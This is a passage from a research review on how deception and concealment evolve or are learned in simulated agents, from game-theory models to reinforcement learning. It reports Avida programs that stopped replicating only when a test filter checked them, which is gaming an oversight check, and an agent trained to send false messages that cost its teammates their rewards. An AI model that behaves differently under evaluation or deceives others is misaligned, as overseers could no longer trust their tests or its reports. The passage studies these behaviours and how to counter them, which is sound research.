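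*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) examines deceivers that avoid punishment by appearing to cooperate. Its agents play a public goods game, in which each player can pay 1 into a common pot, and the total is tripled and shared among all players, including those who paid nothing. Defectors openly refuse to pay, and deceivers secretly do the same. Some agents punish defectors individually ("peer-punishers"), others pay in advance for collective punishment ("pool-punishers"), and loners stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own.

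Deceivers pay a price for keeping up appearances:

cost of deceiving = number of agents to fool × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

Trust is the share of the population that is not openly defecting. If 20% openly defect and the deceiver's skill is 0.5, deceiving each agent lowers the deceiver's payoff by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This loss shrinks as the population appears more cooperative, and deceivers add to that appearance.

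Each simulation had 100 agents, all defectors at first, and lasted 100,000 games. Without deceivers, peer-punishers came to make up 99.8% of the population on average. When Sarkadi and colleagues added deception to the available strategies, the peer-punishers' share fell to 13%, while 32% of agents defected and 30% deceived. They then replaced the peer-punishers with interrogators, which look for deceivers and fine them but leave defectors to the pool-punishers. This reduced deceivers to 22%, but defectors rose to 38%. Cooperation recovered when individual agents policed both defection and deception, case by case.

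*Information-theoretic models of deception* reports a similar vulnerability in simulations based on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. Even a very small, short-lived group of deceivers could shift the population toward exploitation. The deceivers' own survival depended strongly on how much deceiving reduced their payoffs.

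In both models, the designers supplied deception as one of the strategies. The models are therefore evidence about how deception spreads and how to contain it, but not about how a false signal first arises.

### False alarms between neighbours

When caterpillars attack a tomato plant, other tomato plants connected to it by underground fungi produce more defensive enzymes. Some researchers have suggested that the attacked plant is warning its neighbours. Scott, Kiers and West tested this idea in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025), using mathematical models in which neighbouring plants may be relatives but also compete for space.

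Honest warnings did not evolve in Scott and colleagues' main model of plants, even between relatives. If few seeds disperse, neighbours are closely related, but a neighbour saved by a warning then competes with the sender's other relatives, which cancels the benefit. Related robots did evolve reliable signals, but their offspring did not have to compete for places in the same group. Scott and colleagues found that plants could evolve honest warnings if they could direct the warnings at kin, or if their relatives were not also their main competitors.

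Plants could also evolve to give false alarms, which made competitors waste resources on defence. But without a steady supply of true warnings, receivers then evolved to ignore the alarms, so the deception did not last. Scott and colleagues contrast this with the fork-tailed drongo, a bird that usually warns meerkats of real predators but occasionally gives a false alarm to steal the food they leave behind.

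Withholding information was more durable. An attacked plant may release chemicals that act as a cue to the attack, and plants can evolve to suppress them if doing so harms the plant less than preparing would help its neighbours. The plants, like the robots that turned off their lights at the food, benefit when competitors know less. Suppressing some of these chemicals may be impossible or too harmful to the plant, which could explain why neighbouring plants respond in experiments.

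The fungus could also be the sender. It trades nutrients for the plants' carbon, so it benefits when they are healthy. In the model, fungi evolved to detect attacks and warn the other plants whenever the benefit of healthier partners exceeded what the fungi lost by doing so. They never evolved to give false alarms, because these would have weakened their trading partners.

### Conditions and outcomes

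| Conditions | Outcome | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The sender or the receiver loses when the receiver responds | No lasting signals | Noble |
| Receivers lose by responding, but have another reason to be responsive or evolve slowly | Senders manipulate receivers | Noble |
| A receiver with no information does best to respond | Senders are silent and receivers always respond, from most starts | Noble; Hamblin and Hurd; Catteeuw and Manderick |
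| A receiver with no information does best not to respond, and signals are too cheap for full honesty | A mixture of true and false signals | Kane and Zollman; Catteeuw and Manderick |
| A receiver with no information does best not to respond, and signals cost just enough for honesty | Honest signals, from some starts | Kane and Zollman; Catteeuw and Manderick |
| The receiver's best choice is the same whatever the sender's state | Mostly silence | Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi |
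| Winners of fights take extra resources from liars | Lying almost disappears if the penalty is harsh, and persists in some castes if it is moderate | Clark and Kimbrough |
| Deceivers can pass as cooperators | Cooperation collapses unless individual agents police both deception and open defection | Sarkadi and colleagues |
| Neighbours are both relatives and competitors | No honest warnings, temporary false alarms, and lasting concealment where it is cheap | Scott and colleagues |
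| The sender benefits from the receivers' health | Honest warnings and no false alarms | Scott and colleagues |

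## Digital organisms that feigned, bluffed or hid

In the game models, agents chose from a short list of strategies that often included lying. Artificial life researchers, who build lifelike systems in software, have seen misleading behaviour evolve in richer settings. In one case, self-replicating programs stopped replicating whenever a researcher's software tested them, although nobody had given them that option.

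### Programs that stopped replicating under test

Avida is a software world inhabited by computer programs that copy themselves. Copying sometimes introduces mutations, and the programs compete for the resources they need to reproduce. A program can also read binary numbers from its environment, perform logical operations on them and output the results (*Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, 2017). Performing certain operations gives a program a faster processor, so it copies itself more quickly (*Is information a selectable trait?*, 2014).

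The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-replicating programs evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Programs could also gain ground by replicating faster, which would have obscured the effect, so Ofria tried to hold replication rates constant. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes his method. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it; otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

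Replication rates stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

They don't trace the mutations involved, but it is easy to see how selection could have produced this. Halting on a particular set of inputs does a program little harm if those inputs seldom occur outside the test. If a later mutation speeds up its replication, the program still halts in the test, survives, and passes on both traits. The test may even have preserved the halting. If the system also measured parents in the test, a mutant that no longer halted would have looked faster than its parent, and the system would have deleted it.

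The case meets Searcy and Nowicki's three conditions for deception, with software as the receiver. The filter registers that a program is not replicating. It lets the program stay, which benefits the program and would be appropriate if the program were slow, but the program is fast.

Ofria next made the test's inputs random, like those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Programs now used the random inputs to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time. A program that performed an operation half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it in the test. If it passed, it could perform the operation in the population and replicate faster. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a program that had passed were not tested again.

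The erratic programs are a less clear case of false signalling than the programs that halted, which behaved differently in the test and in the population. The erratic programs behaved the same way in both, and one test was too small a sample to reveal their average speed.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because the filter now measured replication in the population itself, a program could no longer benefit from replicating quickly while appearing slow.

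Lehman and colleagues group the case with others in which evolution satisfied a badly specified scoring rule. In one of these, an evolutionary algorithm meant to repair a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. That program would fail in the same way for anyone who used it. The Avida programs are closer to deception because they halted specifically in response to the test's inputs.

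The Avida story is a researcher's recollection. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes through mailing lists and chose 32 of 90 submissions. They describe the collection as fact-checked and first-hand, but for this case they don't report the number of runs, the replication rates or the code of any program that halted. It is therefore unclear how often the behaviour evolved or exactly how the programs detected the test.

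### Threats that exaggerated aggression

Animals often settle disputes by threatening each other instead of fighting, and some of the threats are bluffs. A mantis shrimp spreads its limbs to deter intruders from its cavity, and often does so even when moulting has left it too weak to fight well. In *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (1995), Peter de Bourcier and Michael Wheeler built a simulated world to see how much bluffing would evolve when threats used up energy. They started each run with 30 simulated animals and 1,200 particles of food, scattered over a square 1,000 units wide.

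An animal began with 300 units of energy and gained 45 from each food particle. It lost 1 unit per time step by staying alive, 2 by moving, and 100 by fighting, which happened whenever two animals touched. It died at zero energy and reproduced at 1,000, producing one offspring whose genes could mutate. There was no scoring rule, so a strategy spread only if the animals that used it found enough food to reproduce.

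Each animal had an aggression level, A, which started at 100. It rose by a tenth when the animal moved directly toward another, and fell by a hundredth when it moved in any other way. If another animal was in view, it signalled a threat of strength

S = A + (C/100) × A

where C was an inherited number from 0 to 100. At C = 0 the threat matched the animal's actual aggression, and at C = 100 it was twice as large.

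Threats affected where other animals went. At each time step, an animal moved in one of 36 directions, chosen at random but weighted by

(hunger × food smelled that way) + (aggression × animals seen that way) + (threat from the opposite direction × animals seen there) + 1

Hungry animals tended to move toward food, aggressive ones toward other animals, and threatened ones away from the threat. An animal that drove others away had less competition for nearby food.

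De Bourcier and Wheeler then varied the energy that a threat used up:

| Energy lost per unit of threat | Honest threat at A = 100 | Doubled threat at A = 100 | Most successful animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Those that exaggerated by 75–100% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | Those that exaggerated by 0–50% |

When threats used little energy, the most extreme bluffers did best in every run. When doubling a threat used an extra 20 units of energy, almost half the amount in a food particle, the more reliable signallers always did best, but moderate bluffing persisted. Raising the energy requirement much further, in an attempt to make signals more reliable, killed the whole population.

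De Bourcier and Wheeler concluded that the logic of the handicap principle can hold in a world with many signallers and receivers. Wheeler and de Bourcier (1995) drew the same conclusion from related experiments in *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor*. They argue that a given threat uses up a larger share of a weak animal's energy than of a strong one's. But Bullock (1997) points out in *Evolutionary Simulation Models* that, by the same reasoning, the reward for a successful signal is also proportionally larger for the weak animal, so its proportionally larger use of energy is not enough to ensure honesty.

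De Bourcier and Wheeler's second experiment raises a further doubt. This time the animals could understate their aggression as well as exaggerate it, with threats anywhere from 0 to 200% of the true level. Receivers could evolve too, each multiplying the threats it received by an inherited weight, also from 0 to 200%. Most animals exaggerated by at least half when the penalty for making a threat was low, but most signalled less than half of their actual aggression when it was high.

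In the first experiment, an honest threat was the weakest one an animal could send, so selection for saving energy looked like selection for honesty. Once weaker threats were possible, animals evolved to send those instead.

De Bourcier and Wheeler still see something like the handicap principle here, because receivers compensated by weighting threats at 150 to 200%. If an animal signals half of its aggression and the receiver doubles the signal, the receiver reacts as it would to an honest threat taken at face value, and the signaller uses half the energy.

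By similar arithmetic, the exaggerated, easily produced threats may not have deceived anyone. If every animal doubles the strength of its threats, the most aggressive animal still sends the strongest one, and receivers could recover the true levels by halving what they perceive. A threat gives a false impression of the sender's rank only if it is more exaggerated than other animals' threats.

Receivers evolved to give even the exaggerated threats a weight of 150 to 200%. De Bourcier and Wheeler had considered that receivers might learn to ignore unreliable threats, as theory would suggest. They explain that threats were the only information an animal had about its opponents' aggression. If an animal ignored them, its own aggression would lead it into more fights, and each time step of fighting used more energy than two food particles supplied.

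De Bourcier and Wheeler ran the first experiment many times but show only typical runs and give no statistics. For the second, they discuss two "suggestive runs" and say their analysis is at an early stage.

Noble (1998) notes in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems* that the designers in this line of work fixed the animals' responses to what they saw and their bouts of aggression in advance, so only the degree of exaggeration could evolve. The second experiment also let the receivers' weights evolve, but a threat could still only repel an animal, not provoke it to attack.

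Noble's own simulation of animal contests had no built-in threat signal. Two animals competed for a resource by moving step by step along a scale that ran from fleeing to attacking. Each had information about its own strength and its opponent's position on the scale, but not its opponent's strength. A weak animal could have bluffed by moving close to the attacking end and waiting there.

Noble ran each of six versions ten times, for 5,000 generations per run, and no prolonged threats evolved. Most animals moved quickly toward one end of the scale, and contests lasted an average of 12 steps out of a possible 50. Some weaker animals advanced a little and then fled from a stronger opponent, which might have been a failed bluff, but Noble struggled to confirm the pattern statistically. Bluffing was much harder to identify when it had to develop from ordinary movements than when the designers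 provided a gene for it.

### Prey that evolved to match their background

Unlike the robots that hid food, which could turn off their lights, an animal in plain view cannot stop reflecting light, so it can hide only by blending in with its surroundings. Reynolds (2023), in *Coevolution of Camouflage*, simulated this with populations of 400 prey and 40 predators. The prey were discs, each covered in a coloured texture that an evolving program generated. The predators were neural networks that estimated the most likely position of a prey in an image.

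A typical run lasted 12,000 steps, each of which went as follows:

1. The simulation places three prey at random on part of a photograph, for instance of gravel or fallen leaves.
2. Three predators each pick the point where they locate the most conspicuous prey.
3. If the most accurate predator's point falls on a prey, that prey dies, and an offspring of the other two replaces it. If every predator misses, all three prey survive.
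4. The least accurate predator may starve if it missed and its recent success rate is too low (under 40% of its last 20 attempts). A mutated copy of a surviving predator replaces it.

The predators also learned during their lifetimes, by training on up to 500 of the images they had been shown. They all began as slightly altered copies of a network that Reynolds had trained to find conspicuous discs, so they could catch the first prey, whose random colours usually stood out. To survive, a prey only had to be less conspicuous than one of the two others in the picture.

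Reynolds measured how well the camouflage worked by testing prey against the original network, which did no further learning, and counting how often it failed to find them in ten trials. On a background of redwood leaf litter, the average failure rate rose steeply until about step 5,000 and slowly after that. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve, although the patterns that evolved looked quite different.

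Camouflage was harder to evolve on backgrounds with large areas of a single colour, such as yellow flowers against green. Reynolds suggests that a run might succeed only a half or a third of the time on a difficult background, but nearly always on an easy one.

The measure shows that prey became harder to find for a predator with no experience of that background. It can't show whether prey were improving faster than the predators that kept learning, and Reynolds had no comparable measure of how the predators' skill changed. The published pictures are also a selective sample, which Reynolds acknowledges choosing by hand. Reynolds calls the work an "existence proof" and later added an automatic method of selecting images. The code is public, so others can run the experiment without relying on this selection.

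Earlier, the predators had often picked the centre of the image, which was the average position of the prey, instead of searching for them. Reynolds had to keep prey away from the centre to prevent this. The fixed inputs in Ofria's test had given the Avida programs a similar shortcut.

### How the receivers differed

| | Avida programs | Threatening animals | Camouflaged prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What misled the receiver | A false signal of slow replication | An exaggerated threat | A suppressed cue to position |
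| Receiver | An experimenter's filter | A rival | A predator |
| Could the receiver adapt? | Only when Ofria rewrote it | Only in the second experiment | Yes, by evolving and learning |
| What the designer supplied | No means of deceiving | A gene for exaggeration | A system for generating textures |
| Evidence | A recollection, with no data | Published experiments, many runs of the first, no statistics | A published experiment, with one comparison of two random seeds |

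The Avida case has the weakest documentation, but it is the only one of these cases in which the misleading behaviour was not a variation on something the designer had provided for that or a closely related purpose. Its receiver, a filter, was also the least demanding, because its errors carried no penalty and it kept applying the same rule until Ofria intervened.

Receivers that can adapt may stop responding to a false signal, as the plants in Scott and colleagues' models did with false alarms. The simulated animals could have evolved to ignore threats, but they would then have got into more fights. Camouflage doesn't depend on a response that predators could withhold. A predator that stops searching goes hungry, and better searching makes good camouflage more valuable to prey. Concealment can therefore persist even as receivers keep adapting, whether or not it counts as deception under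 a definition that requires a model of another mind.

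## False messages learned by reinforcement learning agents

Agents with a learned communication channel start by sending numbers or symbols that mean nothing, unlike the robots' lights and the simulated animals' threats, which could affect others from the first generation. Reward alone shapes what a sender transmits and how a receiver reacts, and it can produce misleading messages.

### How a message gets its meaning

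*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) illustrates the process with a game based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees an object and transmits a string of symbols. A receiver sees the string and several objects, and picks one of the objects. Both get a reward if the receiver picks the object the sender saw.

Suppose the object is a cup or a ball and the only symbols are A and B. At first the sender chooses symbols at random and the receiver guesses, so they succeed half the time. If the sender happens to use A slightly more often for the cup, a receiver that picks the cup after an A succeeds slightly more than half the time. Training strengthens that response, which then rewards the sender for using A for the cup even more often. A ends up meaning "cup", but it would have meant "ball" if the sender had happened to use it more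 often for the ball at the start.

Many agents send lists of numbers directly from one neural network to another. Such a channel is "differentiable", which means the training program can calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's action, and adjust the sender accordingly.

Reinforcement learning does nothing to keep messages true once the agents' interests diverge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists three properties that make lying possible: sending a message carries no penalty, the message doesn't commit the sender to any action, and the receiver can't verify it. Economists call such communication "cheap talk".

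### A team with one self-interested member

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to cooperate through a differentiable channel and then retrained one member to pursue only its own reward. They used three tasks, all in grid worlds:

| Task | Agents | Grid | An agent earns a point for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 6 | 24 × 24, with 40% obstacles | Entering a cell that no agent has covered |
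| Split coverage | 6 | 24 × 24, two halves joined by one cell | The same, but only in the right half |
| Path planning | 16 | 12 × 12, laid out like a warehouse | Each of 50 time steps spent at its own goal |

Each agent saw only its surroundings. In the coverage tasks, it remembered where it had been but needed messages to find out where the others had been. In path planning, it knew its own goal but not the others' positions, and two agents could not occupy the same cell.

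The agents communicated through a graph neural network, which treats agents as points and links those within range of each other. At every time step:

1. Each agent's network turns what it sees into a string of numbers, its message.
2. Agents exchange messages with their neighbours, and information can travel over several links.
3. Each agent combines what it has received, using learned weights.
4. From the result, it calculates the probability of each move.

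The combining step is

X′ = X H<sub>0</sub> + S X H<sub>1</sub> + S<sup>2</sup> X H<sub>2</sub> + …

Each row of X is one agent's message, and S records which agents are in range of each other. Multiplying X by S once brings in messages from direct neighbours, and doing so twice brings in messages from two links away. The weights H determine how much each part of a message matters at each distance.

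The cooperative team learned to raise the sum of all its members' rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team's networks, replaced one member and trained the newcomer with this rule:

change in the newcomer's parameters ∝ A × (direction that makes all agents' chosen actions more likely)

A is how much better the newcomer itself did than expected. The newcomer's parameters affect its teammates' actions through its messages, so if a teammate's left turn helped the newcomer, training adjusted the newcomer's messages to make such turns more likely.

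Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the newcomer as simply programmed to disregard the others' rewards, and nobody instructed it to lie or to harm the team. But its training gave it unusual help by using the teammates' own networks to calculate how each change in a message would affect them. Selection on the feeding robots had no such access to the receivers. The experiment therefore shows what a sender trained with that access can do to receivers that cannot adapt.

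### What the false messages did

The table gives average scores over 100 episodes.

| Task | Agent | Its messages blocked | Its messages allowed | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Self-interested | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Average teammate | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Average teammate | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
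| Path planning | Self-interested | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Average teammate | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's score by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. In split coverage, it gained almost entirely at the other agents' expense, since the six agents together covered about 265 cells with or without its messages. In path planning, it gained about 20 steps at its goal, but its 15 teammates together lost about 287.

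To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another neural network, an interpreter, on 50,000 samples from the cooperative agents to reconstruct what an agent saw from the message it sent. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they saw. When the interpreter was applied to the self-interested agent's messages, the reconstructed map of covered cells did not match the cells that agent had covered. In path planning, the reconstructed goal was not its real goal.

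The interpreter was also much less accurate on the self-interested agent's messages. The frozen teammates still read every message in the team's code, so the interpreter is a fair guide to what they took the messages to mean. Otherwise, the lower accuracy would show only that the agent used a different code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested the teammates directly, by training an interpreter on the combined messages inside each agent to reconstruct that agent's picture of what the whole team had covered. The self-interested agent's messages made that picture wrong.

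This meets Searcy and Nowicki's conditions for deception more fully than the 2007 robots did, because blocking the messages showed how much the sender benefited from them.

A control experiment confirmed that conflict of interest was necessary. Blumenkamp and Prorok placed the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid and its teammates in the other. The agents could still communicate but no longer competed for cells, and blocking the messages made no difference to anyone's score.

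The deception stopped working once the teammates could learn again, and their scores returned to about the level of the original teams (67.1, 52.9 and 29.1). The self-interested agent did worse on average than when its messages had been blocked, although its scores varied widely between episodes. The network adds neighbours' messages together without labelling the sender, so the teammates may have learned to recognise suspicious kinds of message. They may also have learned to use them, since a report that is false in a consistent way can reveal where the liar is heading.

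Blumenkamp and Prorok trained only one side at a time, so their experiment can't show whether the self-interested agent would have found new lies once the old ones stopped working. They left joint training to future work.

### What cheap talk can convey

Economists have a theory of which messages last when both sides keep responding to each other. It comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender learns the state of the world, θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. It sends a free message, and the receiver chooses an action, a. In the usual example, their losses are

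receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The receiver's reward is highest when its action matches the state, while the sender's is highest when the action exceeds the state by the bias, b. If b were 0.1 and the receiver treated reports as exact, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would add more, and the reports would no longer convey the exact state.

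A vaguer code can last. Suppose the sender only says "low" when θ is below some boundary t and "high" when it is above. The receiver does best to choose the middle of the range it hears about, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". The boundary must be where the sender doesn't care which message it sends, so its preferred action there, t + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the receiver's two actions:

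t + 0.1 = 1/4 + t/2, so t = 0.3

The receiver chooses 0.15 when it gets the message "low" and 0.65 when it gets "high". A sender that sees 0.3 does best when the receiver chooses 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of those choices. The sender does better by sending "low" when it sees a value below 0.3 and "high" when it sees one above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

Three messages are impossible at this bias. In the derivation that Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, sets out for students, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the three ranges would have lengths w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8. These must add up to 1, which would make w negative. In general, n messages require

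2n(n − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.02 allows up to five messages, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing. Game theorists call this last outcome babbling, and it is an equilibrium at every level of bias.

Both the sender and the receiver benefit from the two-message code. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.031, and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. The conflict of interest here makes messages vague, but the receiver still interprets them correctly, whereas some signals are false in the hybrid equilibrium of the Sir Philip Sidney game.

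### Whether learners reach these codes

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested the theory with two simple reinforcement learners and six possible states. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Most pairs settled on an equilibrium. Messages became less informative as bias rose, and at intermediate levels they conveyed about as much information as the best or second-best equilibrium allows.

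In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found that learning may never settle. They modelled a sender that uses Q-learning and a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it. With 21 states and no bias, stable codes preserved at least 98% of the possible benefit of communication. They proved that when the bias exceeds a small threshold, the sender can never settle on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

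In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender kept exaggerating:

1. The highest states share one or more messages that stay the same.
2. In lower states, the sender starts to use the message that belongs to a slightly higher state, because it wants a higher action.
3. The message for the lowest state falls out of use, except when the sender tries it at random. The receiver learns nothing from it and chooses an average action.
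4. That action suits a sender in a state near the middle, which takes over the message and so escapes the lower states that had been imitating it. The cycle continues.

The code kept changing, but it was more informative than the best equilibrium, and both sides did better. The receiver was not systematically fooled, because its responses always accounted for how much the sender was currently exaggerating. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender to get less information. The frozen teammates in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment were an extreme case, since they did not adjust at all.

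Learning settled in Condorelli and Furlan's study but not in Calvano and colleagues', probably because the two handled exploration differently. Condorelli and Furlan's agents gradually stopped trying other messages, while Calvano and colleagues' sender always kept trying some. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states a general rule that an informative code will not survive training if it isn't an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' result fits this rule in that no single code lasted, but the sender's messages stayed informative as it cycled between codes.

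### From cooperation to pure conflict

Until about 2020, research on agents with neural networks had mostly failed to produce communication between competitors. Michael Noukhovitch and three colleagues argued in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) that it failed because researchers had neglected the cases between full cooperation and full conflict. They moved Crawford and Sobel's game onto a circle. The sender and the receiver each have a target on the circle, and the angle between the targets is fixed at a value from 0° (the same target) to 180° (opposite targets). The sender sends a message, and the receiver picks a point.

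Suppose each agent loses one point for every degree between its own target and the point the receiver chooses. If the receiver knows nothing, both agents lose 90 points on average. If the targets are 60° apart and the receiver learns exactly where its own target is, the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses 60, so both do better than with no information. If the targets are 120° apart, the sender would lose 120 by telling the receiver everything, so it does better to say nothing. A compromise 60° from each target would still help both.

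At 180°, the two losses add up to 180, so one agent can gain only what the other loses. If a message lowers the sender's average loss to 70, the receiver's is 110, and the receiver can get back to 90 by ignoring the message. If the message helps the receiver instead, the sender can get back to 90 by sending random messages. If both agents can learn, neither false nor truthful messages last, and the channel ends up unused.

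The agents trained by Noukhovitch and colleagues fitted this reasoning. They communicated in proportion to their degree of cooperation, and communication could emerge under partial competition with standard learning methods. The researchers also distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, where the receiver would do better to ignore the sender. A message can be highly informative about the sender's influence and still be manipulation.

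Lies can last longer when ignoring messages harms the receiver. Five of the six agents in the coverage tasks sent truthful messages, so a teammate that ignored every message would have missed the true ones as well.

### When agents shape each other's rewards

A message can mislead an agent about the world. Some newer systems also let agents send each other rewards, which change how the recipient learns. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews research on these systems and warns that they give agents new ways to manipulate one another. Most of this research assumes that the agents are alike and have compatible goals.

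The review's main example is a game called Harvest, in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If all the agents pick greedily, the apples run out. Letting agents reward each other can teach them restraint. Chelărescu suggests that an agent with unlimited rewards to give could also reward the others for exploring less, and keep most of the apples for itself.

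Suppose an agent earns 10 points by exploring and 4 by staying where it is. A gift of 8 points for staying raises that option's reward to 12, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours it. While the gifts continue, this looks more like a bribe than a deception, because the recipient's total reward is higher. If the gifts stop once the agent has almost given up exploring, it may keep earning 4 for a long time before it learns that exploring earns more. Catteeuw and Manderick's learners kept answering false signals for a similar reason.

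The Harvest scenario is hypothetical. Chelărescu reports no experiment in which an agent learned to do this, and the evidence in the review mostly concerns how much such agents depend on each other. In one cited study, attackers cut a StarCraft II team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% by altering what a single member observed. Another method, in which novices learn from the behaviour of experts, assumes that both have the same goal.

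A third method rewards agents directly for influencing others:

reward = α × (reward from the game) + β × (influence on other agents)

The weights α and β set the balance between the two. Rewarding influence has improved cooperation, but a lie that changes another agent's action counts as influence just as much as a true report does.

### Telling a false message from noise

An odd-looking message may be a lie, a code that the experimenter doesn't understand, or random output that everyone ignores. The most direct test is to change the message while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the receiver acts differently. One measure of this is

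influence = Σ p(m) Σ p(a|m) log<sub>2</sub> [p(a|m) / p(a)]

where p(m) is how often the experimenter inserts message m, p(a|m) is the probability of action a after that message, and p(a) is its probability averaged over messages. If two messages are equally common, and the receiver turns left 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other, the influence is 0.53 bits. If it turns left equally often after both, the influence is zero and the message cannot be deceiving it.

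Influence doesn't show whether a message is true, or whom it benefits. For that, the experimenter has to block or swap messages and compare the scores:

| Intervention | Ignored message | Helpful message | False message | Disruptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block it | No change | Receiver does worse | Receiver does better, sender worse | Receiver does better |
| Replace it with a true report in the same code | No change | Little change | Receiver does better, sender worse | Receiver does better |
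| Replace it with the sender's message from another moment | No change | Receiver does worse | Sender loses much of its advantage | Little change |

The last column matters because a message can do harm without conveying anything false. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, an adversary could only add messages to what a learning agent observed. It could not hide the truth, alter the rewards or see the agent's actions. It still harmed performance by interfering with how the agent's network learned. An adversary trained differently improved the agent's performance. Neither effect requires the agent to be mistaken about its surroundings.

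Blumenkamp and Prorok blocked messages and read them with an interpreter, but did not swap messages sent at different moments. Swapping them would be most useful for path planning, where the teammates lost much more than the self-interested agent gained. The agent's false goals may have steered particular teammates out of its way, or its messages may have confused the whole team and left the route clear.

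### Keeping messages truthful

The surest way to get truthful messages is to remove the conflict of interest. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes negotiating agents that learned to use messages meaningfully when each received the total reward of both. Reducing the conflict also helps. If the sender in the worked example counted the receiver's loss as much as its own, its preferred action would be only 0.05 above the state, and three messages would be possible instead of two. Relatedness had a similar effect on the robots' lights.

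When the designer can't change the agents' goals, receivers need to keep learning. Retraining the receivers was enough to defeat Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent, although that agent had stopped learning by then. A team with fixed networks would have no protection if it faced such an agent after deployment.

Another option is to penalize false messages. In a simulation, the designer knows the true state and can deduct points from a sender that misreports it. Calvano and colleagues tried a small penalty for departing from a "natural" vocabulary, in which the message for each state is the state itself. The sender adopted that vocabulary but otherwise behaved much as before. A small penalty can therefore make messages easier to read without stopping exaggeration. For rewards that agents send each other, Chelărescu cites a study in which cooperation worked best when the amount given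 was deducted from the giver's own reward. Agents would then also lose reward by bribing others into bad habits, though the study did not test that.

Chelărescu also proposes letting agents refuse rewards from givers with a bad reputation and punish those that gain an unfair advantage. Both measures require an agent to work out who has deceived it, which is especially hard in games where players hide which side they are on.

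Calvano and colleagues found that reducing exploration very slowly nearly always led to a fully truthful code when the sender and receiver had the same interests, but left the sender worse off when their interests differed. A designer who doesn't know whether their interests conflict therefore can't choose an exploration schedule that suits both cases.

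## Agents trained to hide which side they are on

In a hidden-role game, players can reveal their side through their actions as easily as through their words. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) describes these games as a contest between a larger team and a better-informed one. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few werewolves know one another and pose as villagers, while the village votes on whom to eliminate. The werewolves gain whenever the village eliminates a real villager.

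A designer can test whether an agent can learn to mislead others by rewarding it for doing so. If the designer rewards winning alone, the agent will learn to hide its side only if hiding helps it win and training happens to find a way to do it.

### Rescue the General

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, compared agents with and without a reward for deception. They wrote a game for the purpose, whose main version has six soldiers on a map of 32 × 32 tiles:

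| Team | Soldiers | Aim | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | Drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers | 10 for a rescue, −10 if the general dies, −5 if time runs out |
| Red | 1 | Find the general and shoot him | 10 if the general dies, −10 for a rescue, 5 if time runs out |
| Green | 1 | Harvest trees | 1 per tree |

Only the blue soldiers know the general's direction. Each soldier sees only five or six tiles around it. Soldiers can recognise individuals by their colours and so remember what each one did earlier, but only red soldiers can see which team the others belong to. Soldiers can move or shoot but can't send messages, so blue soldiers have to judge from behaviour whom they can trust.

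### A reward for lowering suspicion

A blue soldier that sees a stranger act can use Bayes' rule to update its belief that the stranger is red. It multiplies its old probability by

ρ = π<sub>red</sub> / (π<sub>red</sub>P<sub>red</sub> + π<sub>green</sub>P<sub>green</sub> + π<sub>blue</sub>P<sub>blue</sub>)

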